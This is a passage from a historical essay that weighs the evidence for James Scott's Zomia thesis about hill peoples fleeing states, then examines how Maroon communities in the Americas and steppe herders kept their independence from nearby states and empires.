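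Splitting also helped Leach's Kachin move between rule by chiefs and equality. Under the *gumsa* order, families had fixed ranks, and a chief could claim labour and a thigh of every animal his people slaughtered. A successful chief began to behave like a Shan prince, and if he pressed his followers too hard, they rebelled or left. *Gumlao* villages recognised no hereditary chiefs. Some began with a revolt, but Scott thinks more began when a few families left and founded their own village. Leach noted that leaving was easier for the Kachin than for Shan villagers, who had capital tied up in their rice fields. Inequality could then grow again in the new village. A British officer who marched through the region found a *gumlao* village harder to cross than the land of a friendly chief, because its headman could not control his neighbours.

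Later scholars have found serious faults in this account. La Raw Maran argues that there were no truly *gumlao* villages, only many kinds of *gumsa*, some more democratic than others. Others point out that Leach left out British rule and the opium trade. The British restricted the tolls that chiefs took from caravans and suppressed slaving, so the chiefs lost income and followers. If this is why chiefs fell, then a state helped to produce the equality that Scott sees as a defence against states. Scott replies that none of the critics denies that some Kachin communities were far more equal than others, or that people deposed and deserted autocratic chiefs.

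Clastres went further than Leach. He thought many South American peoples could have produced more food and supported larger governments, but preferred chiefs with little or no power over them. One of Scott's examples from the region is the Siriono of eastern Bolivia. The anthropologist Allan Holmberg took them for survivors of the Stone Age, but they had farmed in villages until about 1920. Influenza and smallpox then killed many of them, stronger neighbours attacked, and the survivors gave up their crops and foraged in small bands, both to avoid capture and because they had too few people left to defend their fields. Their history shows that a simple way of life can be recent, but not that they had rules to keep chiefs weak, which is the harder part of Clastres's claim to prove.

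### Short genealogies and lost writing

Walker reported that the Red Lahu could not recall their grandfathers' names. Scott argues that short genealogies are an advantage because they let people take up or drop kinship ties fairly easily when they join a new village. He says such genealogies are common, though not universal, among marginal peoples. But families that often move and split may also forget their ancestors without meaning to, so short genealogies could have started as a result of mobility and later proved useful.

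Scott extends the argument to writing, though he admits this part is more controversial. Rulers used writing for tax rolls and laws, and a written history is harder to revise than a spoken one when a group changes its allies or its name. He suggests that some hill peoples may once have had writing and been better off without it. Few people in early states could read, so a group of refugees might easily have included nobody who could teach the next generation to read.

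The evidence that any people decided to stop writing is thin and rests heavily on legends, such as the Hmong story that the Chinese have books but the Hmong lost theirs while fleeing. A people that had never written anything could tell the same story to explain why its neighbours had books and it had none. Old texts or inscriptions, or a neighbour's description of them, would be much stronger evidence. Even if the legend is true, it describes losing books in flight, which is different from deciding to stop writing.

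## How well does the evidence support the Zomia thesis?

Historians of Southeast Asia have generally judged that Scott claimed more than his evidence supports. His critics mostly accept that some people fled to the hills, but they doubt that enough did so to explain who lives there, or that hill people organised their lives mainly around avoiding states.

### How many people fled uphill?

In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), Victor Lieberman, a historian of precolonial Burma who reads Burmese records, reviewed Scott's references to flight and discounted most of them. Some concern people who left China, so they aren't evidence of flight from Burmese or Thai kingdoms. Others describe moves from one hill district to another. Sangermano's description of the emptying villages along the Irrawaddy never mentions the hills.

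Lieberman added the evidence he could find in his own reading. Two early European accounts of Pegu mention flight into the jungle but don't specify whether it was upland or lowland. A Burmese prince who failed to take the throne fled to the wilds in 1714 and had a son there with a tribal woman. *Zomia reconsidered*, a commentary on the article, quotes his conclusion that, except perhaps in central Vietnam, this is "a rather limited record of displacement and flight".

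The evidence from China is better, but little of it concerns Southeast Asia. Scott's main source, Wiens, wrote almost entirely about movement within what is now China. The earliest specific migration into the Southeast Asian hills that Lieberman could find in Scott's book followed a failed Lahu revolt in 1807. Lieberman also cites Michaud's historical dictionary, which dates the first migrations of the Hmong and related peoples "presumably" to the eighteenth century and the substantial ones to the 1860s to 1890s. The best-documented refugees therefore arrived in roughly the last 250 of the two thousand years Scott covers.

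A thin record does not prove that few people fled, because an official could note that a man had left his village without knowing where he had gone. But Lieberman points out that Burmese records report unauthorised movement in detail, so a mass flight uphill should have left some trace.

A small flow would have left much less trace, and over two thousand years it could still have changed who lived in the hills. Suppose that each year newcomers from the valleys make up a share *m* of the hill population, and that they have as many children as everyone else. After *t* years, the share of hill people's ancestry that goes back to the original residents is

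original share = (1 − *m*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Over two thousand years this falls to half if *m* is only 0.035 percent. In a hill population of one million, that means about 350 newcomers a year, few enough to go unrecorded in a royal chronicle. If the newcomers all came within 300 years, the same fall would take about 2,300 a year.

Lieberman's objection is therefore stronger against mass flight than against the claim that most hill people descend largely from valley people. But the formula counts everyone who came up from the valleys, including traders, farmers looking for land, and captives taken by hill raiders. Even if geneticists found that most hill ancestry came from the valleys, that would not show that most of those ancestors were fleeing a state.

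Lieberman also rejects Scott's comparison of Zomia with the American swamps where people hid from slavery. Those swamps were practically empty until the refugees came, whereas the hills of Southeast Asia already had inhabitants, whose own population growth could also have filled the hills. Lehman, who studied the Chin of western Burma, described a population "explosion" in the northern Chin Hills in the sixteenth century.

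### Scott's sources on Burma

Scott read only a little of the Burmese evidence, all of it in translation. Lieberman found that Scott cites four of the more than ten thousand royal orders in a published collection. Lieberman also lists errors. Some are minor, such as dating a Lao revolt of 1827 to the late nineteenth century. Others affect the argument. For example, Scott cites Lieberman for the claim that more than half of the Burmese crown's hereditary servicemen were slaves or their descendants, but Lieberman had put the figure below 40 percent.

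Lieberman also objects to the limit of about 300 km that Scott sets on a state's power to collect grain and labour. Burma's last dynasty collected large amounts of rice from Lower Burma, 700 km from its capitals. Scott's own remarks on water transport could explain this, since the Irrawaddy connects the two regions, but Lieberman complains that Scott never combined the two ideas. Lieberman's point about land is harder to answer. In the same period, peasants in Upper Burma abandoned royal service partly because land there was very scarce. Scott assumes that land was plentiful and that people moved to escape the king's demands. Where land was scarce, a family might have left even under a lenient king.

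The historian Mandy Sadan raises a similar problem about the Kachin. She has studied both everyday and ritual Jinghpaw, the language of the largest Kachin group. In her review of the book, Sadan (2010) criticises Scott for relying on Leach, who admitted to being "frequently bored by the facts" and told readers they could skip his chapter on Kachin history. Scott uses Leach's *gumlao* villages, which had no hereditary chiefs, as a leading example of resistance to states. Sadan replies that people in these villages still held different ranks based on kinship, even after violently overthrowing a chief.

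She also places the *gumlao* of Leach's nineteenth-century sources in a particular crisis, when the British were advancing to the west and south and the Taiping and Panthay rebellions were shaking China to the east. Kachin groups were seeking a good position among several states as much as they were resisting any of them. If she is right, these villages show how people responded to one century's upheavals, which is weak support for a strategy that supposedly lasted two thousand years.

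Other Kachin do not fit the link between altitude and independence. The earliest direct descriptions of the Singpho, the Jinghpaw of Assam, date from the 1820s and show them settled in the lowlands. They still practised the kind of ancestor worship that scholars usually associate with shifting cultivation in the hills. Some of their chiefs could read Assamese or Burmese, and Sadan has found no sign that Jinghpaw speakers once wrote their own language and later stopped. Later, the British Indian Army recruited most eagerly from the groups living highest in the Kachin mountains.

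Sadan accepts that people fled the lowlands, but she objects to treating flight as the main force that produced hill society. According to a note to her review, Scott had read it and thought it fair comment. Her evidence removes one of his best examples, but it does not affect the Chinese records of the campaigns against the Miao, which he did not take from Leach.

### Similar societies where no state threatened

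Lieberman's other large objection is that Scott explains hill society by pressure from the valleys and pays little attention to conditions in the hills. He tests Scott's explanation against Borneo. If swidden farming, scattered settlement and many local languages developed as defences against states, they should be less common where no state threatened people. According to *Zomia reconsidered*, Lieberman found nearly all of these features in the interior of Borneo, where no predatory lowland state surrounded the hills.

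This test depends on knowing what happened in Borneo before outsiders wrote about it. Borneo had a coastal sultanate at Brunei, but Penn Museum's *Dayaks and Forests of Interior Borneo* describes knowledge of the island's people before the nineteenth century as frustratingly limited. Archaeologists did very little digging in the inland mountains until recently. They have since found traces of sago plots that fed highlanders up to 2,300 years ago, as Archaeology's *The Landscape of Memory* reports. Sago is a hardy starch crop, but the plots don't show why the highlanders chose to grow it.

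New Guinea is a cleaner comparison. Traders and slavers from the islands to the west reached parts of its western coast but, as Lieberman notes, had little or no effect on the western interior. They did not reach even the coast of what is now Papua New Guinea, yet farmers there lived in small communities without a state.

These comparisons show that such a way of life can develop without a state to flee. They do not rule out that states influenced it in Zomia, because villages could scatter for different reasons in New Guinea and Guizhou.

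Even in Burma, the enemy was not always a state. Lehman found that the Chin usually fought lowland bandits and independent local leaders, although they liked to think these rivals were agents of the Burmese king. Hill groups also raided one another for slaves, selling some captives to the lowlands and keeping many others. A village therefore had reason to choose a site that was hard to reach even if no state threatened it.

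### Raids and tribute in Assam

Scott emphasises hill people's desire to keep away from the valleys, but *Keeping the Hill Tribes at Bay* (2012), by the anthropologist Jelle Wouters, describes hill people who wanted what the valleys had. It examines the Ahom kingdom, which ruled much of the Brahmaputra valley in what is now Assam, in northeastern India. The surrounding hills produced less food than the plains, and their inhabitants came down to trade salt for grain and goods, or to take what they could not buy.

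Wouters draws on a study by the historian Lakshmi Devi to describe a recurring pattern. Hill people raided the plains and carried off grain, tools, weapons and captives. The Ahom king sent an army, which usually found the village empty because its people had gone into the jungle or higher up. The soldiers recovered some of the goods and burned the houses, but the villagers soon rebuilt and after a time raided again.

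Unable to stop the raids by force, the Ahom king let hill groups collect goods and labour from certain villages at the foot of the hills, and reduced the taxes those villages owed him. In return, the hill groups promised not to raid. This arrangement was called *posa*. King Pratap Singh, who reigned from 1603 to 1641, granted such rights to the Aka, Dafla, Miri and Abor. The British later replaced these levies with cash payments, including 5,000 rupees a year to the Monpa of Towang.

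Some hill people went further and founded states in the valley. The Ahom crossed the Patkai range from the hills of Upper Burma and western Yunnan in 1228. The Jaintia extended their rule from the hills to the plains in the sixteenth century, and inscriptions there call their king "Lord from the Hills". Wouters argues that hill people founded most of the valley's precolonial states. Some descendants of the people of several of these kingdoms now live in the hills, so a family's ancestors might have moved down as conquerors and back up after a defeat.

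Wouters also looked for memories of flight in the region's origin stories and found very few. In a Garo story, the ancestors came from Tibet, passed through the valley and settled in the hills. The Mikir say they moved down to live under Ahom protection because Khasi chiefs kept harassing them. In their story, hill people seek out a state to escape their neighbours, which is nearly the reverse of Scott's account. Wouters warns that nobody can verify such stories, but they are still a useful contrast with the traditions of the Tengger highlanders of Java, who commemorate their escape every year.

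But raiding and evasion could go together. The empty villages that the Ahom army found are good evidence that the hills worked as a refuge, at least for a few weeks at a time. People could raid a kingdom because it had trouble catching them afterwards. Scott knew about raids and tribute, and gives the example of Kachin who controlled the area around Bhamo, in the Burmese plains, and appointed its headmen. Wouters complains that Scott mentions such cases and then returns to flight as the main story. He also points out that Scott is inconsistent in counting slave raids among the ways that valley people became hill people, because captives dragged uphill did not choose to evade the state.

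Wouters suspects that colonial rule partly created the sharp line between hill and valley. After annexing Assam, the British pushed hill people off land they had used in the plains, classed it as "wasteland" and gave it to tea planters and settlers from Bengal. They then drew an "inner line", beyond which people needed permits to travel. Trade continued, but contact became less frequent. Wouters (2023), in *Colonial Lines and Postcolonial Conflicts in North East India*, adds that independent India kept this way of administering tribes and territory. Scott takes much of his evidence from colonial descriptions, so some of the separation he attributes to people avoiding states may have been caused by the colonial state keeping them out.

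Scholars of northeast India disagree about Scott's approach. Guite's paper *Against State, Against History* rewrites the past of the region's hill tribes as a history of communities at the margins of states. Guite later published a book with the same title, which Haokip (2020) praises in *Wilful Statelessness in Upland North East India* for moving that history away from the "state centres". Kar warns in *Seeing Like a Scott* that histories inspired by Scott have unintentionally strengthened identity politics and a kind of primitivism.

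### Cities and terraces in the mountains

If high ground prevented states and cities, archaeologists should not find them there. Leadbetter and Sastrawan assembled three cases from Southeast Asia, mainly from discoveries made since Scott's book was published. They chose places outside his Zomia to see whether his ideas apply more widely. Their findings therefore bear on the general claim that mountains hinder states, and only indirectly on who settled the hills of Burma or Yunnan.

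The first case is Mahendraparvata, the early Khmer city in Cambodia's Kulen mountains. Forest now covers the site, so archaeologists mapped it from the air with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Some of the pulses pass through gaps in the leaves and reach the ground. The maps show remains across 144 square kilometres, with a denser core of 48. The remains include a probable palace, neighbourhoods marked by mounds, and many kilometres of banks and ditches running north–south and east–west. Builders left some of the monuments unfinished, and some of the waterworks may never have worked properly.

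According to later inscriptions, the first Angkorian king took power at Mahendraparvata around 802. The lidar maps and excavations suggest that the city they document was Mahendraparvata. It had the region's first large enclosed reservoir, a type of structure for which Angkor later became famous. From the mountains, the state could also control the headwaters of the rivers that supplied the plain. Leadbetter and Sastrawan conclude that the early Khmer state developed in the mountains and the plain together.

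This is strong evidence against a rule that civilisation stops at a certain altitude. It is weaker evidence against friction of terrain, because the Kulen mountains are only about 30 km from central Angkor, a little over two days' travel even at Ainslie's pace through the Shan hills. A court in the plain could send people and supplies there with far less effort than it would need to hold a distant mountain district.

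In central Java, the Dieng plateau lies more than 2,000 metres above sea level and still has nine Hindu shrines, probably from the seventh or eighth century. Thomas Stamford Raffles, who governed Java for Britain from 1811 to 1816, claimed that foundations of hundreds more were visible. Excavators have found Tang dynasty pottery from China and a piece that probably came from the Persian Gulf. Several inscriptions acknowledge the authority of a king or high noble of Mataram, the kingdom in the plains, and villages lower down served the plateau's religious institutions. The routes up to Dieng had stone staircases of more than a thousand steps each, so people could reduce the friction of terrain where they had a reason to.

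Further east, mountain communities around the Javanese volcanoes Merapi and Merbabu produced many manuscripts between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. About four hundred are now in Indonesia's national library. They cover history, politics, poetry and magic, and draw on Buddhist, Hindu and Muslim traditions. The scribes took part in the culture of the lowland royal courts, were in touch with them and showed no sign of hiding from them. Communities in Java's Tengger highlands, which are also volcanic, did avoid the courts.

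The Ifugao of northern Luzon provide both the best support for Scott's thesis and the most awkward exception to it. Archaeologists excavating the village of Old Kiyyangan found household remains from as early as 1050. Before 1300 the villagers ate mostly starchy crops such as taro and yam. Rice appears around the mid-sixteenth century, as the village expanded and the Spanish began to colonise the Philippines. The archaeologists think that lowlanders fled to the highlands and that the Ifugao took them in, switched to irrigated rice and greatly enlarged their terraces. The extra food helped them resist the Spanish for most of the colonial period.

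The timing supports Scott's claim that people fled to the highlands to escape states, because the village grew and changed its crops as a foreign power took over the lowlands. But the change in crops contradicts his account of how farming protects people from states. The Ifugao moved towards the crop he considers most useful to rulers, and settled densely enough to defend themselves. More recently, the terraced area has held about 300 people per square kilometre. The evidence from Old Kiyyangan also shows that people lived in the highlands at least five hundred years before the Spanish came, so the refugees joined an existing society. Nobody has shown that they outnumbered the people already there.

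Upland states are easier to find outside Southeast Asia. In *When Do Civilizations Climb Mountains?*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky points to the Inca and Aztec empires and the Merina kingdom of Madagascar. The Merina case interests him most because Madagascar's first settlers came from Borneo, which never had a highland kingdom like the one their descendants built. He asks what explains the difference but offers no answer. One of his readers, Xavier Marquez, suggested that distance from wherever a state first arises matters more than altitude. People avoiding a highland state would then move downhill, which fits the wet forests below the Inca empire. This version of Scott's idea still treats some places as refuges from states, but they no longer have to be in the mountains.

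### Which version survives?

The evidence easily supports the claim that some hill people descend from refugees, and even Lieberman and Sadan accept that flight took place. The claim that most of them do is well supported only for particular peoples, above all the Hmong of mainland Southeast Asia, and remains unproven for Zomia as a whole. The lack of documents cannot rule it out, because it requires only a small flow of refugees each year, which could have gone unrecorded. Excavations in Burma or Yunnan like those at Old Kiyyangan could test the claim by showing whether hill villages grew when nearby kingdoms made their heaviest demands.

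The claim that hill people designed their whole way of life to avoid states fails as a general account. Similar societies developed in New Guinea without a state nearby, the Ifugao resisted Spain by growing more rice, and the neighbours of the Ahom organised much of their dealings with the valley around getting a share of its wealth. Scott's defenders can still point to groups that avoided states on purpose. Wouters cites the anthropologist Sara Shneiderman's work on the Thangmi, who live in Nepal, India and China, as recent evidence of this. He also quotes Nicholas Tapp's view that "much evidence is on Scott's side" even if he "over-painted" it.

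Scott is easiest to defend when he describes independence as something hill people negotiated. He wrote that hills and valleys can only be understood together, and that many people in each had ancestors from the other. On that reading, the Ahom frontier is a good example. Its hill people traded with the king, raided him, took his payments and disappeared uphill when his army came. They were willing to deal with the state, but could refuse its terms because they had somewhere to go.

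## How did communities of escaped slaves survive beside the colonies they had fled?

The Maroons were people who escaped from slavery in the Americas and formed their own communities, along with their descendants. Historians know the Maroons' origins as refugees, but can't say how many of Zomia's hill people descend from refugees. Slaveholders counted their losses, and colonial governments passed laws to stop escapes. Suriname, a Dutch plantation colony on the north coast of South America, offered 5 florins for the return of a runaway in 1685 and up to 50 by 1698. After 1721, running away was punishable by death. The historian Silvia de Groot, in *From Isolation Towards Integration* (1977), gives an estimate of 6,000 Maroons there in 1738, beside about 50,000 slaves and 2,000 whites. She infers that more than a tenth of the slaves had run away, although some of the 6,000 must have been born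 in the forest.

Far more slaves left for a few days or weeks and came back than joined a Maroon settlement, and many settlements did not last. *Maroon Societies*, edited by the anthropologist Richard Price (1996), collects studies of bands that survived for less than a year and of states with thousands of members that survived for generations.

### Barriers, hidden paths and informers

A good site was hard for soldiers to reach but close enough to the plantations for Maroons to get what they could not make. In Jamaica, some of the most famous groups lived in the Cockpit Country, where the limestone has worn into deep canyons and sinkholes. Water and good soil are scarce there, as *Runaway Slaves in Latin America and the Caribbean* points out, so planters probably had little use for the land. In Suriname, Maroons went upriver past rapids into forest that stretched far to the south.

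A refuge could disappear on a small island. Planters on the Danish island of St Thomas had cleared its natural forest by the 1730s. Maroons there had been living in sea cliffs and caves, but organised hunts drove them to look for boats to other islands. A few built huts among the tall sugar cane, which hid them for about six months until the harvest. *Maroon Communities in the Circum-Caribbean*, by de Groot, Christen and Knight, describes these cases and how Maroons in Cuba hid their fortified settlements, called *palenques*.

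In 1830 a Spanish commander, Antonio de León, described a *palenque*, a settlement of escaped slaves, that he had attacked near Santiago de Cuba. The huts were too low to see over the bushes, and each had two doors. They stood so far apart that his men could surprise only two or three at a time. A few steps further on he found himself in a ditch full of pointed sticks. Beyond it was a steep hill with two narrow, winding paths. People from the *palenques* travelled along river beds to avoid leaving a trail, and scouts kept watch around the settlement. Official reports of attacks rarely mention the capture of more than three people at once. Like the hiding villages of the Karen, these settlements were small and seldom had more than 50 inhabitants. Nearly all were men, so few families grew up there, even though a site might stay in use for decades.

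A *palenque*'s captain might not let a newcomer leave the area for two years. This was a reasonable precaution, because anyone who knew the way in could lead soldiers there. In 1739 an act of Jamaica's assembly, published by the University of New Brunswick, freed five people who had done so. Three were men who had been captured by the Maroons and then guided a party to a Maroon town. One of the two women, Venus, had told a colonel that most of the fighters were away and it was a good time to attack. The colony paid the five owners £180 in all, less than the yearly salary it set for each white official who was to live among the Maroons. Baruch College's *Maroons and their Communities*, a summary of an essay by Price, links early Maroon societies' strict leadership and mistrust of newcomers to constant war.

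Maroons had helpers on the plantations. Slaves sometimes gathered goods and left them at an agreed spot, and the Maroons then staged a raid to collect them. Relatives in the Maroon communities and on the plantations visited each other. But other slaves had reason to hate the Maroons, who destroyed their gardens and kidnapped women.

### Palmares, Jamaica, Suriname and the Great Dismal Swamp

| Refuge | Number of people | Duration | Force sent against it | How it ended |
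|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmares, Brazil | Estimates of 11,000 to more than 20,000 | About 1605 to 1694, with a last village until 1714 | Repeated expeditions, including eight in 1672–1680 | A colonial army destroyed its main base |
| Jamaican Maroons | About 1,000 in 1739 | From 1655 to the present | Two regiments and the militia in the 1730s; more than 1,000 soldiers in 1795 | Treaties in 1739; Britain deported one town after the second war |
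| Ndyuka and Saamaka, Suriname | About 2,500 to 3,000 each in the 1760s | From about 1700 to the present | Many expeditions, including 1,000 soldiers in 1749 | Treaties in 1760 and 1762 |
| Great Dismal Swamp, United States | Unknown | Until the end of slavery | Patrols and slave hunters | No treaty |

Palmares was a group of villages in the hills behind the sugar coast of Pernambuco. Its people moved several times over more than a century, so the name covers more than one place. Lyons (2024), in *Palmares*, counts eight unsuccessful expeditions against it between 1672 and 1680. Palmares recovered from them, but *Original documents reveal new aspects of the history of Palmares*, a Pesquisa FAPESP article on the historian Silvia Lara's research, reports that colonial forces had destroyed the main villages before the peace of 1678. Gana Zumba, the leader of Palmares, then agreed to obey the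 colonial government and to hand over everyone who had not been born there. In return, the governor freed those born in Palmares and gave them land at Cucaú.

Within two years Gana Zumba had been assassinated, and colonial troops had destroyed Cucaú and re-enslaved its people. In 1682 the Portuguese Crown recognised the agreement and ordered an investigation, too late to save the settlement. Many people had refused to move to Cucaú. Their leader, Zumbi, held out in the Serra da Barriga, a range of hills, until an army that included many Indigenous soldiers took it in 1694. The victors received land in the area, which made it harder for Maroons to return. The size of Palmares may have made it more vulnerable, since thousands of people in large towns could not slip away as easily as fifty in a *palenque*.

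The Jamaican Maroons were far fewer. Some of their earliest members were slaves whom the Spanish had freed when the English invaded in 1655. By the 1730s they had one large band in the west of the island, led by Cudjoe, and an alliance of towns in the east. In 1734 the colony's government told the king that fear of the Maroons had made several planters abandon their settlements. Britain had already sent two regiments, and by 1739 both sides were close to exhaustion. Cudjoe signed a treaty on 1 March, and the eastern Maroons signed a similar one a few months later.

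The Maroons of the Great Dismal Swamp, on the border of Virginia and North Carolina, are much harder to compare with the others because they left very little written evidence. Most of what is known about their settlements comes from the archaeologist Daniel Sayers, who excavated patches of dry ground inside the swamp. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who lived there.

### Why colonies offered terms

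Suriname's governor, Jan Jacob Mauricius, explained in 1749 why he wanted a treaty with the Maroons. Each expedition against them cost more than 100,000 guilders. Even a successful one only destroyed a few villages and killed or captured a few people, and within a year or two the Maroons had as many villages as before. The expeditions also showed slaves the forest paths that led to the Maroons. He proposed one very large campaign followed by a peace modelled on the Jamaican treaties. Mauricius was arguing with councillors who opposed any peace, so he had reason to stress the cost of war. But even if the true figure was half what he claimed, one expedition cost as much as paying the later treaty's highest reward, 50 guilders, for each of a thousand returned runaways.

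The campaign of 1749 went largely as Mauricius had planned. A thousand soldiers destroyed three villages on the Saramacca River, and Adoe, a chief with about 1,600 followers, agreed to peace. The colony had promised to send presents. Mauricius wanted thirty soldiers to take them, but his councillors thought this too expensive and sent a few whites with twenty carriers. A rival chief killed the party. Adoe, who never received the presents, decided that the peace had been a trick and went back to war.

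By the late 1750s the colony of Suriname was in financial difficulty, and slaves from timber plantations on the Tempati had joined the Maroons of Djuka Creek, now called the Ndyuka. During their raids the Ndyuka left letters offering peace. The letters were from a man named Boston, who later took the treaty oath on behalf of other chiefs. The colony replied in 1758, and the two sides made peace in October 1760. The Saamaka, further west, made peace in 1762, and a smaller group, the Matawai, in 1767. An article in the *Journal of Legal Pluralism* (1996) puts both the Ndyuka and the Saamaka at between 2,500 and 3,000 people at the time. They had gained their freedom about a century before the Netherlands abolished slavery in Suriname.

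The Maroons in Jamaica and Suriname could remain free without defeating the colony if they survived each attack and made the next one look like a waste of money. Raiding helped because it gave planters a reason to want peace. A governor had no reason to offer a treaty to a settlement that never troubled anyone, although he also had less reason to attack it.

### What the treaties exchanged

The Jamaican treaty recognised Cudjoe's people as free for ever and gave them 1,500 acres. They could sell livestock and crops such as coffee and tobacco, but needed a magistrate's licence each time. In return, Cudjoe promised to "take, kill, suppress or destroy" rebels anywhere on the island and to fight any foreign invader. He also had to send back new runaways, and the assembly set a reward of ten shillings for each one. Two white men were to live in his town. He could punish his own people but not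 execute them.

Another article required the Maroons to clear and maintain wide roads from their town to two neighbouring parishes, and to a third if they could. They had relied on the difficulty of the ground for more than eighty years, and now had to help make that ground easier to cross. Similarly, in Suriname, the Dutch expeditions that brought the promised presents also mapped the Ndyuka villages, according to Suriname.nu's *The Ndjuka (Aukaners) Peace Treaty (1760)*.

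The 1760 treaty with the Ndyuka kept them further away, requiring their villages to be at least two days' or ten hours' travel from any plantation. No more than ten or twelve people could come to town to trade at one time, and twelve sons of prominent families were to live in Paramaribo, the capital, in effect as hostages. The treaty with the Saamaka survives, along with their answers, in Sranan, the creole language in which a Dutch official read it to them. Arends and van den Berg translate it in *The Saramaka Peace Treaty in Sranan*. The Saamaka had to return runaways, even those who said their masters had mistreated them. They also promised to fight the Ndyuka if the Ndyuka broke their own peace, and never to join them against the whites. Mauricius had recommended this, writing that the government should divide the Maroons and "if possible, sow dissension among them".

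Each treaty also had to settle who counted as a Maroon. The Palmares agreement decided this by place of birth, so Gana Zumba had to give up followers born elsewhere, some of whom had perhaps lived under him for many years. Cudjoe had to return slaves whom his men had captured, but people who had fled to him in the previous two years could choose whether to go back to their owners or stay under his command. His treaty was therefore much easier on those already living with him, and most of the burden fell on slaves who had not yet escaped. The Portuguese attack on Cucaú is one reason why Cudjoe's agreement held for more than fifty years while Gana Zumba's split his followers at once, and these different terms may be another.

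### How far did the treaties close the refuge?

In Jamaica, the treaties largely closed the Maroons' refuge to new runaways. The Maroons hunted runaways as they had promised, and the National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* describes the treaties as having removed a major obstacle to slavery. The Maroons also had their own reasons to keep runaways out. The island was small, and even before 1739 they had often been unwelcoming to newcomers, because more people meant more mouths to feed and more attention from the British. Yet Maroons from Accompong, another of Cudjoe's towns, helped rebellious slaves in 1742, so not everyone kept the promise.

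The treaties also weakened the Maroons who had signed them. White settlers moved into land that had been too dangerous to farm, and border disputes began within the year. The British gradually gave more power to the white superintendents in the towns and put Maroon slave hunters under white officers. By 1795 the people of Trelawny Town, Cudjoe's old base, had too little land for their growing numbers and disliked their new superintendent. After the authorities had two Maroons publicly whipped by a recaptured runaway for stealing pigs, the town went to war.

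The governor sent a regiment of 1,000 infantry, plus militia and other units, against the about 660 men, women and children of Trelawny Town. The other Maroon towns did not join the revolt, and Accompong sided with the British. Trelawny Town's fighters still held out for five months in the Cockpit Country and inflicted heavy losses in ambushes. They surrendered when the British threatened to use more than a hundred Cuban dogs trained to hunt Maroons. The British had promised not to deport them but shipped them to Nova Scotia. The survivors later moved to Sierra Leone.

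The settlement was less effective at returning runaways in Suriname, where Maroons had much more land and less reason to fear newcomers. De Groot writes that they handed over some runaways, but grudgingly. Sergeant Frick, the first official posted among the Ndyuka, complained in 1762 that runaways were armed and resisted capture, and he asked for handcuffs. The Ndyuka later imprisoned him for a time.

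Slaves kept escaping, and from about 1765 some of them formed a new group, the Boni. The colony had no treaty with them. It built a chain of military posts around the plantations, bought slaves to serve as soldiers, and in 1773 received 800 troops from the Netherlands. When it asked the older groups for help, the Saamaka and Matawai refused because the fighting was too far away. The Ndyuka attacked the Boni in 1777, after the Boni began moving onto Ndyuka land, but reached an agreement with them the same year. That agreement ended in 1791, and further fighting led to the deaths of the Boni chief and several of his warriors in 1793. The Ndyuka then kept the remaining Boni under control. The treaties therefore turned earlier refugees against later ones, but mostly where the earlier groups' own territory was threatened.

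### Did the Maroons ever leave the colonial economy?

*Maroon Societies in the Caribbean*, an encyclopedia article, argues that few Maroon communities, if any, cut themselves off completely from the plantations. It points out that most runaways were grown men, so a community had to find women to last. Maroons also needed guns, powder and metal tools, which were hard to make in the forest. People in Palmares bought weapons from colonists with gold and silver taken in raids, and traded food for tools. Even the small *palenque* near Santiago sent wild honey and beeswax by boat to Jamaica and Hispaniola.

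This trade also gave some colonists a reason to protect Maroons. At Le Maniel, in the mountains on the border between French Saint-Domingue and Spanish Santo Domingo, Spanish merchants sold the Maroons' goods and warned them when the French were coming. When soldiers arrived, the Maroons crossed the border, then came back to rebuild their huts and gardens. In the 1780s the Maroons tentatively agreed to settle on French land and hunt runaways, but backed out in 1786. The French suspected that Spaniards who profited from the trade had talked them out of it.

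The Suriname Maroons could supply most of their own food and building materials. They got salt from palm ashes and oil from palm kernels, and kept new plots ready for planting in case they had to flee. They still needed manufactured goods, and raided more as their numbers grew. During the talks of 1762, the Dutch tried to persuade the Saamaka to accept other presents instead of gunpowder. The Saamaka held out for powder and shot, saying that they wanted to hunt and to fire salutes for their dead. If the colony supplied their ammunition, it could in principle also cut them off, and presumably both sides understood this.

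The main evidence that some communities lived with little outside trade comes from Sayers's finds in the Great Dismal Swamp. He found few manufactured objects at sites deep in the swamp and concluded that people there had lived largely from what the swamp provided. But a household that owned a good knife would have used it for years and taken it when they moved, so finding little metal in the ground is weak evidence that people never traded for it.

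Maroon communities came to depend less on new recruits. Birth rates rose after the treaties, when families no longer had to be ready to run, and communities could grow without taking people from the plantations. They depended on trade for longer, but the colony did not rule them. The Ndyuka and Saamaka went to its markets under its restrictions and returned to villages where they chose their own chiefs. Their position looks unusual today. The New York Review of Books, in an essay on Price's work, doubts that any free black community outside Suriname still treats its eighteenth-century treaty as binding, although some Jamaican Maroons still live in their own towns. Distance had protected the Saamaka from slaveholders, but the reservoir of a hydroelectric dam later flooded about half of their land.

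## How did mobile herders stay outside farming empires?

Herders on the Eurasian steppe, the belt of grassland from Ukraine to Manchuria, stayed free of farming empires mainly by moving. They lived in the open, where an army could see their tents and animals from far away, without the forest and broken ground that hid the Maroons. For about two thousand years, some of them also got goods from those empires through trade, raids or payments for peace.

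### Wealth that could walk away

Herders in Mongolia kept sheep, goats, horses, cattle and camels, and moved them between pastures through the year. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, in a chapter of *Empires* (Alcock, D'Altroy and colleagues 2001), explains why this wealth was hard to tax. A ruler could store farmers' grain cheaply in one place, but confiscated animals needed daily care and fresh pasture. Herders all raised the same animals, so the ruler could hardly trade them to other herders for something he lacked. A family that disliked his demands could also leave with nearly everything it owned.

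Steppe rulers faced these problems too. They therefore made irregular demands, mostly for military service, and their men had to come at short notice with their own horses, weapons and food. They spent little on war, and loot could bring in more than they spent. A Chinese emperor, however, had to tax and conscript peasants for each campaign. His army could drive herders away from the frontier, but it could not farm most of the land they left, and the herders returned when it withdrew.

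Mobility had limits because herds need particular pastures in particular seasons. An enemy who held the winter grazing could do great harm to herders without catching any of them, and French forces later exploited this weakness in Morocco.

### Darius and the Scythians

The classic account of retreat as a defence is that of Darius, king of Persia, who crossed the Danube in about 513 BCE to attack the Scythians north of the Black Sea. Herodotus writes in the *Histories* (A. D. Godley's translation, 1920) that Darius grew tired of chasing them and told their king, Idanthyrsus, to fight or submit. Idanthyrsus replied that he was living just as he did in peacetime. He said his people had no towns or crops to defend, and that if Darius wanted a battle, he could try to find and destroy their fathers' graves.

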